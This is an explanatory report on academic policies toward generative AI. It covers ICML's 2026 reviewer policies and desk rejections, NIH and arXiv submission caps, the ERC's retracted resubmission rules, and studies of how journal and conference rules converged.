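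In the second survey, about 40% strongly preferred the ban when answering as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. When answering as authors, about half would have required reviewers of their own papers to avoid LLMs. Across the surveys, about 70% said they were likely to use an LLM to polish their reviews. About 40% said that losing LLMs as a writing aid would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. The chairs decided to allow polishing because of this last answer.

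Only about one in seven people replied to each survey, and the chairs called the error bars large. With 74 replies, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even if the people who replied were typical. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply.

The choices people made a few months later confirmed that the field was divided, but showed less demand for reviews without AI than the survey had. Kim and colleagues report that authors required the conservative policy for 29% of papers in the main track, well below the half that the survey had suggested. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and half accepted either.

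### How ICML matched papers with reviewers

Each reviewer received one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Authors stated whether their paper required the conservative policy. Papers that did went only to reviewers following it, while other papers could have reviewers under both policies.

The chairs had to make sure that enough people would review without AI. ICML already required one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, called a reciprocal reviewer. The chairs added that any reviewer who was also an author of a paper requiring the conservative policy, which barred AI use in reviewing, must be willing to follow that policy.

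Reviewers could not see which policy a paper's authors had chosen, so they could not hold that choice against the authors. The conservative policy governed about 53,000 reviews and the permissive policy about 34,000, so most of the reviewers who accepted either policy seem to have worked under the conservative one.

### Desk rejections for breaking the policy

On 18 March 2026 ICML's chairs announced that they had desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers had used LLMs after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, gave these figures:

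- They detected violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers.
- Of those reviewers, 398 were the reciprocal reviewers for the 497 rejected papers.
- The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.
- For 51 of the 506, more than half of their reviews broke the policy. The chairs deleted all of these people's reviews and removed them from the pool.

The chairs first wrote that all 506 were reciprocal reviewers, but corrected this on 26 March. A person checked every suspected violation before the chairs acted. The chairs estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the conservative policy. They also said that their method might catch only the most careless users, and that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

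### Was it fair to reject the papers?

The best argument for the rejections is that the reviewers had consented. Among reviewers who had stated a preference, the chairs assigned the conservative policy only to those who had chosen it or accepted both. The conference system reminded reviewers of their policy on every paper. Some authors had also relied on the promise when they asked for reviews without AI.

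The chairs needed a penalty that mattered to reviewers. Reviewing is unpaid, so removal from the pool is a mild punishment that some reviewers might welcome. If the chairs' checks also miss most violations, a light penalty is unlikely to deter anyone. The chairs had also given notice before submissions closed, when Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties could lose all their papers.

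But most papers have several authors, and the reviewer's co-authors had broken no rule and had little chance to prevent the violation. The chairs had urged group leaders to be vigilant about the papers they put their names to, which makes sense when the problem is in the paper. Reviews, however, are confidential, so a co-author who asked to see one would be inviting the reviewer to break another rule.

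The reciprocal system offers a partial answer. Each group of authors nominated one member to review in return for having its own paper reviewed, so the chairs could say that a group whose nominee broke the rules had not done its share. This is why the other 108 reviewers, who had done the same thing, lost no papers through the reciprocal rule. The condition is fair to authors who chose their nominee and knew the risk, but much harder on a student whose supervisor made the choice, and for whom a rejected paper may mean a delayed degree or a weaker job application.

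One violation was enough to lose a paper, so co-authors faced the same penalty whether the reviewer had used an LLM once or for every review. The chairs could instead have barred offenders from submitting to the next conference. That would have been a slower and probably weaker deterrent, but future co-authors would have known about the ban before starting work with the offender.

Kim and colleagues also report that the chairs acted only on reviews written under the conservative policy, even though the same check flagged a larger share of reviews under the permissive one (about 2.9%, compared with 1.5%). A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble next time therefore has a good reason to choose the permissive policy, even if they don't intend to use AI.

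### What difference the policy made

The ICML chairs also ran an experiment on the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy, randomly moving 10% to the conservative policy and leaving the rest under the permissive one. Acceptance rates were nearly the same, at 27.0% under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, as were average scores, at 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved that difference.

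For a second comparison, the chairs randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, 1,008 to the conservative one and 912 to the permissive one. The researchers compared the two groups' reviews of the 940 papers that had reviewers from both, and again found no real difference in scores or quality ratings.

The experiment measured the effect of the policies, which is smaller than the effect of AI itself because many reviewers did not comply. Pangram's software classed 48% of a sample of reviews by the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared with 35% for the permissive group. The policy therefore changed what some reviewers did, but the 13-point gap is too small to rule out a moderate effect of AI on scores, so Emi's suspicion that AI makes reviewers more generous could still be correct.

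In July 2026 the researchers also ran an anonymous survey of reviewers and area chairs, which received 1,486 replies. Among reviewers under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Respondents often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. The survey excluded people the chairs had caught, and fewer than one in ten of those eligible replied, so the true rates could be quite different. Even so, the results suggest that the chairs found only a small part of the violations.

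In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, the reviewer xz-liu describes using an LLM under the permissive policy to check whether a paper's results were comparable with those in the work it cited. The check revealed unfair comparisons that xz-liu would otherwise have missed. ICML allowed reviewers to ask an LLM about connections with related work but not about weaknesses. The two were hard to separate here, because a question about related work also revealed a weakness.

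The same researcher received a review with more than twenty criticisms, several of them factually wrong, and suspected, without proof, that its writer had used an LLM. xz-liu concluded that AI makes careful reviewers somewhat better and careless ones much worse, and that conferences should exclude people who repeatedly write bad reviews, whether or not they use AI. ICLR had come close to this position. The difficulty with it is that somebody has to read each review carefully enough to know that it is bad, and area chairs often lack the time.

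### Reviews that the venue itself asks an AI to write

By late 2026, one reason for the early bans had become much weaker. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-generated reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. Elsevier's argument that reviewing is beyond AI's abilities is hard to maintain after this result, but its concern about confidentiality still stands.

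Better AI reviews do not alone justify letting reviewers submit them as their own. As Emi pointed out, many authors have probably asked an LLM to criticise their paper before submitting it, so they learn little from a reviewer who does the same. An editor who wants an AI review can get one directly, and will then know which opinion came from a person. The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, did this by adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

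In 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested an LLM built into its reviewing system. For each paper assigned to a participating reviewer, the conference chose at random whether the reviewer would work without the LLM, with the LLM and little guidance, or with the LLM and more structured guidance. Because the conference supplied the tool, reviewers did not have to send confidential papers to a service they chose themselves.

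## Why did funders and arXiv begin to limit how much one person can submit?

Rules on AI-written text did not reduce the number of papers and applications that editors, grant panels and preprint moderators had to read. They had no more time than before, while AI let researchers write faster. Journals that handle manuscripts through the ScholarOne platform received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 17% growth the year before, according to Dahl (2026), who runs the platform.

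Some institutions therefore shifted their attention from the text of submissions to their number. NIH capped each lead researcher's applications in July 2025, and arXiv capped each submitter's papers in October 2026. In between, the European Research Council (ERC) announced longer waits for rejected applicants, then withdrew most of the change within two weeks. Limits appeal to institutions that cannot reliably detect AI text, because enforcing them doesn't require knowing how a submission was written.

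### The NIH notice of July 2025

NIH issued its notice on 17 July 2025, according to Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, and applied it to applications due from 25 September. NIH (2025) said it had evidence, which it did not describe, that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the scientists who lead a funded project, to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It acknowledged that relatively few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, but said that a rapid flow of applications from one person could unfairly strain its review process.

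NIH responded with a rule about originality and a cap of six applications per principal investigator per calendar year. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count toward the cap, as do applications on which an investigator is one of several principal investigators. Training grants and conference grants are exempt.

Under the originality rule, NIH does not consider an application to be the applicant's original ideas if AI "substantially developed" the whole or any section of it. Applicants may still use AI for "limited aspects or in specific circumstances". NIH said it would keep using the latest technology to detect AI-generated content. If it finds such content after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, the US government office that handles misconduct in health research. NIH can also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or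 suspend or end the grant without waiting for the outcome.

This was much stricter than the policies of NSF, which only encouraged applicants to disclose AI use, and the UK funders, which allow AI use even for help with hypotheses.

NIH applies its annual cap according to the date on which its advisory councils consider an application, so one due in October 2025 counted toward the 2026 limit. The University of California, San Francisco's guidance for its researchers, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, lists the dates and makes investigators responsible for tracking their own totals in NIH's online system.

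### What "substantially developed by AI" leaves open

NIH did not define "substantially developed" in the notice. The phrase could refer to the share of the words that came from a chatbot or to the source of the ideas, and the two can come apart:

- A researcher works out a whole project, dictates notes and has a chatbot write the text.
- A researcher gets the central question from a chatbot, then writes every word alone.
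- A researcher writes all the science and has a chatbot draft the plan for sharing data.

NIH justified the rule by saying it expects research teams to propose original ideas. By that reasoning, only the researcher who took the question from a chatbot did something wrong. But detection software examines text, so it would probably flag the dictated application and miss the borrowed question. The data-sharing plan has little to do with originality, yet a strict reader could count it as a section that AI substantially developed.

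Reading the phrase as a limit on who writes the text would also be hard to reconcile with NIH's earlier acceptance of hired grant writers, because they could then write text that a chatbot may not.

NIH's wording on what happens after an award is broader still. It refers to "the detection of AI", without the word "substantially", so in theory a single AI-polished paragraph could lead to a referral. In its May 2026 reminder to researchers, NIH said it did not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible research practices, and it listed editing and polishing as permitted uses. Its examples of possible misconduct included presenting AI-invented references as real, copying substantial text with AI tools without disclosure, and generating a whole application that may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information. The ordinary definition of misconduct already covered the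 false or copied content in these examples. The Office of Research Integrity was still writing its own guidance.

NIH had written in 2025 that it would not regard applications substantially developed by AI as original. In its later reminder, it added that it would not consider them at all, and it advised researchers to describe in their applications how they had used AI. Applicants who follow that advice may give NIH evidence against their own proposals. UKRI and Wellcome removed that risk by promising that declaring AI use would not affect the assessment.

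Universities have left individual researchers to deal with the uncertainty. Before UCSF sends an application to NIH, the principal investigator must certify that it contains their own original ideas and "is not substantially developed by AI", either as a whole or in any section. The investigator therefore has to decide what NIH meant and sign a statement that could count against them if NIH disagrees. The University of Utah tells its researchers that NIH may deem applications substantially developed by AI non-compliant.

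### The European Research Council's longer waits

The ERC funds researcher-led basic science across the European Union and beyond, with an annual budget of €2.3 billion to €2.7 billion. Its 91 panels meet in Brussels for one week to shortlist proposals and another to interview applicants. Leptin wrote in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (16 April 2026) that the system had worked well when each panel had 50 to 150 proposals, but that some now had more than 250. A panel that spends 40 hours reviewing has less than ten minutes for each proposal if it has 250, compared with 16 minutes each if it has 150.

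Leptin said the ERC had already simplified the procedure, enlarged its panels and asked people to apply only when their ideas were mature. None of this was enough, so the ERC decided to make more rejected applicants wait longer before reapplying.

Proposals that fail at the first step receive a B or, if the panel rates them lower, a C. Under the existing rules, a researcher with a B had to miss the next annual call, and one with a C had to miss the next two. The ERC (2026) planned to add a year to each wait. It would also have limited each person to one proposal across the 2027 programme. For Synergy Grants, which fund small teams, one ineligible member would have disqualified the whole team. Previously, the team could have continued without that person.

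Researchers objected at once. Their open letter to the ERC appeared on 21 April, and over 1,000 people had added their names by the end. They argued that the longer waits would punish good proposals and push applicants towards safe ones. They also expected the change to fall hardest on young researchers and on countries with weaker funding systems, according to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*. Science Business pointed to another grievance, that the rules applied retroactively. People rejected in 2024 and 2025 had applied expecting to wait one or two years if they failed, and the ERC was now lengthening that wait.

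On 29 April the ERC (2026) restored the old waiting periods for its 2027 Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants, which go to individual researchers at successive stages of their careers. It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which go to teams, so a recent first-step rejection in any of these schemes can now bar someone from applying for one. It left the rules for 2028 undecided.

### Whether AI caused the rise at the ERC

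Leptin did not mention AI in the letter. Science Business reported that applications to many calls grew by more than 30% a year, and the timing fits the spread of chatbots. But the ERC had a similar surge before ChatGPT was released. Applications for Advanced Grants rose by 42% in 2020, when the success rate was already only 12%, according to Science Business' *ERC records increase in grant applications* (2020).

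Other causes are plausible. An ERC grant can transform a young scientist's career, because the winner can take it to another institution. Before the ERC existed, researchers who did not want to move often had to wait for their professor to retire or die, as the neuroscientist Bart De Strooper explained in Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. The Association of ERC Grantees believes that universities have partly outsourced their judgement of researchers to the ERC, which may give their staff another reason to apply.

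The ERC wrote of managing growing demand with "an unchanged total budget". As applications grow, a flat budget forces panels to reject a larger share of them, and many rejected applicants reapply. De Strooper, in The Transmitter, compared the ERC to a healthy plant in a pot that is too small. The signatories of the open letter asked for another €500 million a year.

The ERC was also about to enlarge the pool of applicants. In the April announcement, it widened eligibility for Starting Grants to anyone up to ten years past their PhD and for Consolidator Grants to anyone between five and fifteen years past it. It gave the good reason that careers develop at different speeds in different countries and fields.

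AI would make it easier to act on any of these incentives, so it has probably contributed, but nobody outside the ERC can tell how much from panel totals alone. AERG's *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals* (2026), a letter from the grantees' association, asked the ERC to share what it had found about the causes, to allow a more targeted remedy. NIH's case is different, since it is hard to see how one person could write more than 40 distinct applications for a single round without a great deal of help.

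### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv had tried several narrower measures before it limited numbers. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new submitters to obtain an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it threatened authors who submitted unchecked AI output with a year's suspension.

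arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set a high bar for suspension, quoted by CERN Courier (2026): "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that do not exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This catches authors who did not read their own manuscript, but a moderator still has to deal with a trivial paper whose references are all genuine.

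From 1 October 2026, each submitter may send arXiv up to two new papers per calendar month and have up to three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and volunteer moderators restricted the few who went well beyond it. AI has removed that limit. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

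Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. arXiv's staff complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by 404 Media (Gault, 2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality work. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

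The evidence that AI drove this growth is stronger than at the ERC, but mixed. Moderators, who see the papers, report a marked increase in dense, AI-written ones. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in the two years that the total doubled. But the blogger paulgp found that the number of machine learning papers grew 18% a year both before and after 2024. These findings could both be true if authors increasingly chose the artificial intelligence category for work they once would have filed elsewhere, or if the jump came after paulgp's data ended.

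arXiv received another record number of submissions, 42,152, in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly rise of about 3% over the previous two years. One month is too short to show whether the cap works, but there is no sign yet that it has slowed growth. This is not very surprising, because most researchers never write two papers in a month, so the cap restricts only a small group. It could still help moderators if that group was submitting the worst papers.

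### Who pays for a cap

The table compares the three limits.

| | NIH | ERC, as announced on 16 April 2026 | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Six applications a year | Longer waits after rejection, and one proposal in the 2027 programme | Two papers a month, three active at once |
| People counted | Every principal investigator on the application | Each applicant | Only the person who submits |
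| Cost of a rejection | A resubmission uses another of the six | Two missed calls after a B, three after a C | The rejected paper uses one of the two |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Longer waits withdrawn, with wider restrictions kept for Synergy Grants | In force as a stopgap |

NIH and arXiv can enforce their caps without accusing anyone of using AI. The limit is the same for a scientist who writes unaided and one who runs a team of AI agents, and neither risks being wrongly flagged by an AI detector. A cap also makes researchers choose among their own ideas, which they can usually do better than an overworked moderator.

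But the limit also applies to people who never use AI. Avasthi (2026), a preprint advocate who disclosed that Claude organised the post's first draft, objects that if a few authors cause most of the strain, arXiv should act against them. Avasthi says the cap will affect, for example, a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work and a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers count towards the limit but papers withdrawn before announcement do not, so authors also have a reason to hold back anything a moderator might dislike. This could include the null results and odd findings that journals rarely want.

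arXiv's method of counting makes the cap weaker against the people it was meant for. The astrophysics journal editor who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate in this way, and Avasthi notes that a paper mill could do the same. A researcher who works alone has nobody to take turns with. arXiv could close the gap by counting every author, but then a student might be unable to post a paper because a supervisor's name was already on two others.

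NIH counts an application toward the cap for each person who leads it, so the cap limits the heads of large groups, who submit several projects of their own and co-lead colleagues' applications as well. Some may let junior colleagues lead instead, which could help the juniors' careers or change only who is named as leader.

Early-career researchers have the most to lose from rules on reapplying. Under the ERC's plan, someone who received a B in 2025, eight years after their PhD, would have missed the 2027 call, their last chance at a Starting Grant. They would then have had to compete for a Consolidator Grant against people up to fifteen years past the PhD. Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, suggested that longer waits could also widen the gap between countries, because applicants from Central and Eastern Europe win far fewer grants and often have less practice at writing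 proposals.

NIH's limit of six applications a year leaves most early-career researchers enough room to revise and try again. The ERC's plan would have prevented many of them from applying in 2027, which probably explains much of the anger. NIH's limit seems the easiest of the three to defend, because few people reach it and because it counts everyone who leads an application, which makes it harder to get around than arXiv's.

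### Alternatives to caps

The ERC's critics mainly wanted a two-stage process, in which applicants first submit a short proposal and only the best go on to write a full one. Science Business' *More than 1,000 scientists reject new ERC resubmission rules* reports that the signatories thought this would allow stronger filtering early on. Panels would read less per applicant, but short proposals are also quicker to write, especially with AI, so the number of applicants could rise again. Another option is a lottery, in which a panel removes the weak proposals and draws the winners at random from the rest. This would save the hours spent ranking proposals of nearly equal merit, but somebody would still have to read every proposal first. Each extra application would also increase a person's chance of winning, so a lottery would probably need its own cap on applications.

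Avasthi proposes that arXiv automate more of its checking. Papers linked to their raw data, code and version history would go through quickly, while papers without these records would wait for a closer look. Software could also test whether the statistics match the deposited data. Honest researchers produce such records as they work, and faking them for hundreds of empty papers would be much harder than generating the text. The idea suits experimental and computational work better than theory, where a paper may have no data behind it. It also depends on tools that arXiv is still building. Avasthi complains that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the cap but has set no criteria for lifting it.

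## Did the separate rules converge?

The rules converged only on some points. In surveys from 2023 and 2024, every publisher, journal and conference that addressed AI authorship prohibited it, and nearly all the publishers and journals with a policy asked authors to disclose AI use. Outright bans on AI-written text became rare within a year. But venues still disagree about images, penalties, what a disclosure should contain, and whether reviewers may use private tools.

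Institutions' rules converge when they become more alike on the same point over time. Journals agreed about AI authors from the first weeks of 2023, so their rules on that point had little room to converge. Convergence is also harder to measure when some institutions have no rule, because they may permit the practice, rely on older rules or not have considered the matter.

| Point | Early 2023 | Latest evidence | Did the rules converge? |
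|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an author | Every policy on the point refused it | Same | They agreed from the start |
| AI-written text | Bans at *Science* and ICML, disclosure at *Nature* and *JAMA* | Wide acceptance of AI editing, disagreement about drafting | Partly |
| AI-made images | Most venues had no rule | Some ban them, others allow diagrams | No |
| Duty to disclose | Most policies had one | Most still do, with more exemptions for editing | Yes |
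| Where and what to disclose | No common practice | No common practice | No |
| Reviewers uploading manuscripts | Few rules on AI | Wide agreement against public tools, disagreement about private ones | Only on public tools |
| Penalties | Misconduct at *Science*, silence in many policies | Anything from a correction to the loss of a paper, still silence in many policies | No |

### What publishers and journals had written by October 2023

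*Publishers' and journals' instructions to authors on use of generative artificial intelligence* (*BMJ*, 2024) was the most useful early count. Ganjavi, Eppler and colleagues searched the websites of the 100 publishers with the most journals and of 100 leading journals. They chose the journals by H-index, which depends on how many articles a journal has published and how often they are cited. Two team members collected the data independently, and a third settled disagreements.

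They searched on 19–20 May 2023 and again on 8–9 October, so the study shows how the rules changed over five months. The May results also appeared in a preprint, *A Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (Ganjavi, Eppler and colleagues, 2023).

| | May 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers with guidance on generative AI | 17 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
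| Journals with guidance | 70 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Publishers refusing AI authors | 16 of 17 | 23 of 24 |
| Journals refusing AI authors | 67 of 70 | 85 of 87 |
| Journals banning AI in preparing a manuscript | 4 | 1 |
| Publishers specifying what to disclose | 7 of 17 | 18 of 24 |
| Journals specifying what to disclose | 31 of 70 | 35 of 87 |
| Journals contradicting their own publisher | 2 | 12 |

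The figure of 24 publishers understates coverage. The five largest publishers all had guidance, and the 24 published about 17,000 of the 28,060 journals on the list, or 61%. Many of the others were small university presses, and 30 of the 100 may be "predatory" publishers, which take authors' fees without providing proper review.

The journal figures, by contrast, overstate how many separate decisions editors made. Springer Nature published 19 of the 100 journals and the American Chemical Society another 10, so two organisations' decisions account for more than a quarter of the sample.

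### Authorship and text

All the policies in the study prohibited AI authors, except a few that did not mention authorship. Editors had agreed on this before anyone began counting policies, so the only change was that more journals wrote the rule down.

The number of journals banning AI in manuscript preparation fell from four in May (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, *Bioinformatics*, *Blood* and *Science*) to one in October (*Science*). This slightly overstates the change, because *Blood* still refused AI-written text and left the count only for accepting AI-made graphics. *Science* lifted its ban about five weeks after the October search.

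*Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 200 highest-ranked medical journals with 140 drawn at random from the rest of the ranking, two from each block of 100. In July 2024, 80% of the top journals and 52% of the others had their own guidance or linked to their publisher's. Most of the remaining journals only referred authors to COPE, the ICMJE or WAME.

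None of the 232 journals with guidance of their own banned authors from using AI. Wherever they addressed the following points, they also agreed on them:

- Authors may use AI to edit language.
- Authors must check what AI produces.
- Authors must document their use of AI.
- An AI system cannot be an author.

By mid-2024, medical editors had stopped arguing about whether authors could use AI at all, but they disagreed about whether authors could use it to write the manuscript, analyse and interpret data, or generate images.

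Even the agreement is more limited than it appears. Only about half of the journals with guidance told authors to check AI output, and only a third of the top journals addressed using AI for data analysis. At the other journals, an author cannot tell whether the editors would object to it.

Computer science conferences were slower to write rules. *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined 64 leading conferences over two successive years, usually 2024 and 2025. The number with a policy on AI rose from 18 in the first year to 32 in the second. By the second year, 12 of the 13 AI conferences had rules for authors, compared with 10 of the 29 in computer systems and none of the seven in theory.

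Nahar and colleagues also rated each policy's leniency from 1, for restricting almost all uses of AI, to 5, for allowing almost all uses without reporting. The ratings became less spread out, with their standard deviation falling from 0.90 in the first year to 0.79 in the second. Of the 18 conferences that had author policies in the first year, 15 kept the same rating in the second and three became slightly stricter. Another 13 adopted an author policy in the second year, and 11 of them received a 4, for allowing most uses with detailed reporting.

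The drop is small, and the ratings depend on how people read vague wording. But it suggests that the conferences became a little more alike because those adopting rules for the first time made similar choices. The conferences that already had rules mostly kept them unchanged.

### Images and disclosure

Rules on images became less alike. In January 2023 most venues had no rules on AI-made figures. In May, Emerald was the only publisher whose guidance Ganjavi and colleagues recorded as banning them. *Nature* announced its own ban in June, and BioMed Central had joined Emerald by October. The medical journals were divided in 2024, and since August 2026 Elsevier has allowed AI-made diagrams that *Science* still refuses.

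Almost every policy written in 2023 required disclosure of generative AI use, including those of all 24 publishers and 86 of the 87 journals. The remaining journal, *Science*, did not need a disclosure rule because it prohibited that use.

Journals did not agree on where authors should disclose their use of AI. In May, 73% of journals with guidance mentioned the methods section, 49% the acknowledgements and 14% the cover letter. Some gave authors a choice. By October, the share mentioning the methods section had fallen to 64% and the share mentioning the cover letter had risen to 20%, while the acknowledgements stayed at 49%. Elsevier asked for a separate section in its journals.

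The share of publishers that specified which details to disclose, such as the tool's name, its version and the purpose of using it, rose from 41% to 75%. Among journals, the share fell from 44% to 40%, probably because the journals that adopted rules later wrote shorter ones.

Editors also used different words for the duty to report AI use. Some told authors to "disclose" it and others to "acknowledge", "describe" or "document" it, and Ganjavi and colleagues point out that these terms have distinct meanings in publishing. Authors disclose a conflict of interest but acknowledge a colleague who helped, so a journal that asks for AI in the acknowledgements places a program among the people being thanked.

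### Reviewers and penalties

Medical journals agreed much more on protecting manuscripts than on whether reviewers could use AI. Of the 98 top journals with their own guidance for reviewers, 50 prohibited AI use, as did 16 of the 35 in the random sample. Li and colleagues had found a similar split that summer, although nearly all the journals with guidance barred reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools.

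Three of the computer science conferences had rules for reviewers in the first year, and 11 did in the second. As the new rules came in, the average leniency rating for reviewer rules fell from 3.00 to 2.18, while the average for author rules stayed close to 3.6. The conferences thus moved towards trusting authors and restricting reviewers, as journals and funders had done.

Publishers and funders could easily agree on a blanket rule against uploading confidential text while the best-known chatbots were public tools, but they have since disagreed about private tools. By 2026 the DFG, Springer Nature and ICML's permissive policy all allowed some use of confidential text in private tools, while Elsevier and the British funders still prohibited it.

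Penalties differ most, partly because so many policies omit them. Nahar and colleagues found no mention of sanctions in the policies of three big computing societies, the ACM, the IEEE and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and criticised the conferences' policies for the same gap. Where a rule has no stated penalty, the editor or chair decides what happens to an author who breaks it. At the other extreme, ICML's chairs rejected 497 papers in 2026 over their reviewers' conduct.

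### Why did separate bodies write similar rules?

No authority made publishers agree, so it is worth asking why they agreed as much as they did. Sociologists have a well-known theory of how this happens. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, an article that first appeared in 1983, asked why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as each tries to change for its own reasons. They proposed three pressures:

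- **Compulsion:** an organisation follows the demands of a government or of another body that it depends on.
- **Imitation:** an organisation that is unsure what to do copies others.
- **Professional norms:** people with the same training and the same professional bodies reach for the same answers.

Professional norms best explain the rule on authorship. Springer Nature, the *Science* journals and the JAMA Network all refused AI authors before COPE issued its statement, so they cannot have copied it. Medical editors had used criteria for decades that held authors accountable for their papers, and editors elsewhere held similar views. Once someone submitted a paper with ChatGPT in the byline, editors only had to apply a standard they already shared.

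Institutions that wrote their rules later imitated others more. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's text outright, and a Springer Nature journal copied its publisher's wording almost unchanged. Yin and colleagues found that around 90% of the top medical journals and 80% of the others referred to COPE, the ICMJE or WAME, most often the ICMJE.

A reference to COPE is weaker evidence than copied wording, though. In October 2023, 82% of the leading journals cited their COPE membership, but only 10% linked to its statement on AI. Some publishers and journals that linked to the statement had rules that did not fully match it.

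Comparing medical journals' policies with guidance from COPE, the ICMJE and WAME gives a rough test of how much that shared guidance mattered. All three bodies covered AI authorship, documentation and the checking of output, and journals agreed on these points. But journals also agreed in allowing AI for language editing, which none of the bodies addressed. And about half of the journals with their own guidance for reviewers prohibited them from using AI, although all three bodies allowed it. Copying from these bodies therefore can't fully explain the similarities between journals' rules, even in medicine, where the bodies have the most influence.

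Journals probably agree on language editing because editors already accepted commercial editing services. They had little reason to object when a chatbot did the same work, and did not need to check what other journals had decided.

Computing conferences that adopted their society's policy had more uniform rules, as measured by leniency, than those that wrote their own. Eleven of the 64 conferences adopted the policy of the society they belonged to, and all 11 received a leniency rating of 4. The 20 that wrote their own author rules received ratings from 1 to 5.

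The 11 seem to have borrowed a ready-made policy because it saved work, rather than because their society required it. A society can instruct its own conferences, but many ACM and IEEE conferences did not mention their society's policy, and some wrote rules that departed from it. UIST, an ACM conference on user interfaces, accepted no AI-generated content, although the ACM allowed most uses with disclosure. CVPR, an IEEE conference on computer vision, was more lenient than the IEEE.

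Publishers had the most power to impose common rules, because one office can write a rule for thousands of journals, but even their journals' rules converged slowly. In October 2023, 15 of the leading journals had guidance on their own websites as well as from their publisher, and in 12 cases the two conflicted.

Eight British funders negotiated a joint statement, which is a more direct way to arrive at similar rules than the theory describes. The statement does not fit neatly under any of the three pressures, because no funder could force the others to sign and none was copying an existing text. It aligns their rules only loosely, since each funder can still set different rules of its own.

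### Why the details still differ

The shared guidance did not cover most of the points where journals disagree. COPE told authors to disclose their use of AI but gave them no standard statement, so each publisher wrote its own. Ganjavi and colleagues also found no sign that any publisher or journal had used a formal consensus process, in which a panel of experts votes on successive drafts until they agree. Medical researchers often develop reporting guidelines this way, but the process takes much longer than the few weeks many editors spent writing their AI rules.

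Institutions also revised their rules at different times. The number of journals contradicting their publisher rose from two to 12 over the five months, but most of these contradictions were probably delays rather than disagreements. Elsevier had added a section on images to its company-wide policy, and its leading journals had not yet updated their own pages. At least 12 of the 15 journals with both kinds of guidance were Elsevier titles, so at least nine of the 12 contradictions involved the company. Even so, an author who read only the journal's page would have followed the wrong rule.

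Some differences have good reasons. A biology journal has to worry about fake micrographs, while a theory conference may receive papers with no images or data. Other differences may reflect resources. In the random sample of medical journals, higher-ranked journals were more likely to have guidance, and Yin and colleagues suggest that lower-ranked ones may lack the money or awareness to write it.

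Later researchers have put more weight on such differences than DiMaggio and Powell did. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review by Boxenbaum, describes a shift towards recognising that organisations face a mixture of pressures and respond to them in different ways. A medical journal owned by Elsevier, for example, has to reconcile its publisher's rules with those of the ICMJE, which are more permissive about reviewers' use of AI.

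Publishers can also agree on principles without agreeing on detailed rules. In November 2026 seven university presses, led by Bristol and Cambridge, launched a University Press Charter. It had 138 signatories in 31 countries at its announcement, according to the Association of University Presses' *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (2026). The signatories promise to develop "responsible approaches to artificial intelligence" and to keep human judgement at the centre, according to the founders' news release, the Society for Scholarly Publishing's *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (2026). A press could keep these promises under almost any of the rules on text, images or disclosure described above. One of the founders, University of London Press, has its own *Artificial Intelligence policy*, which sets out what its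 authors may do and must disclose.

### Was the variety a cost or a useful experiment?

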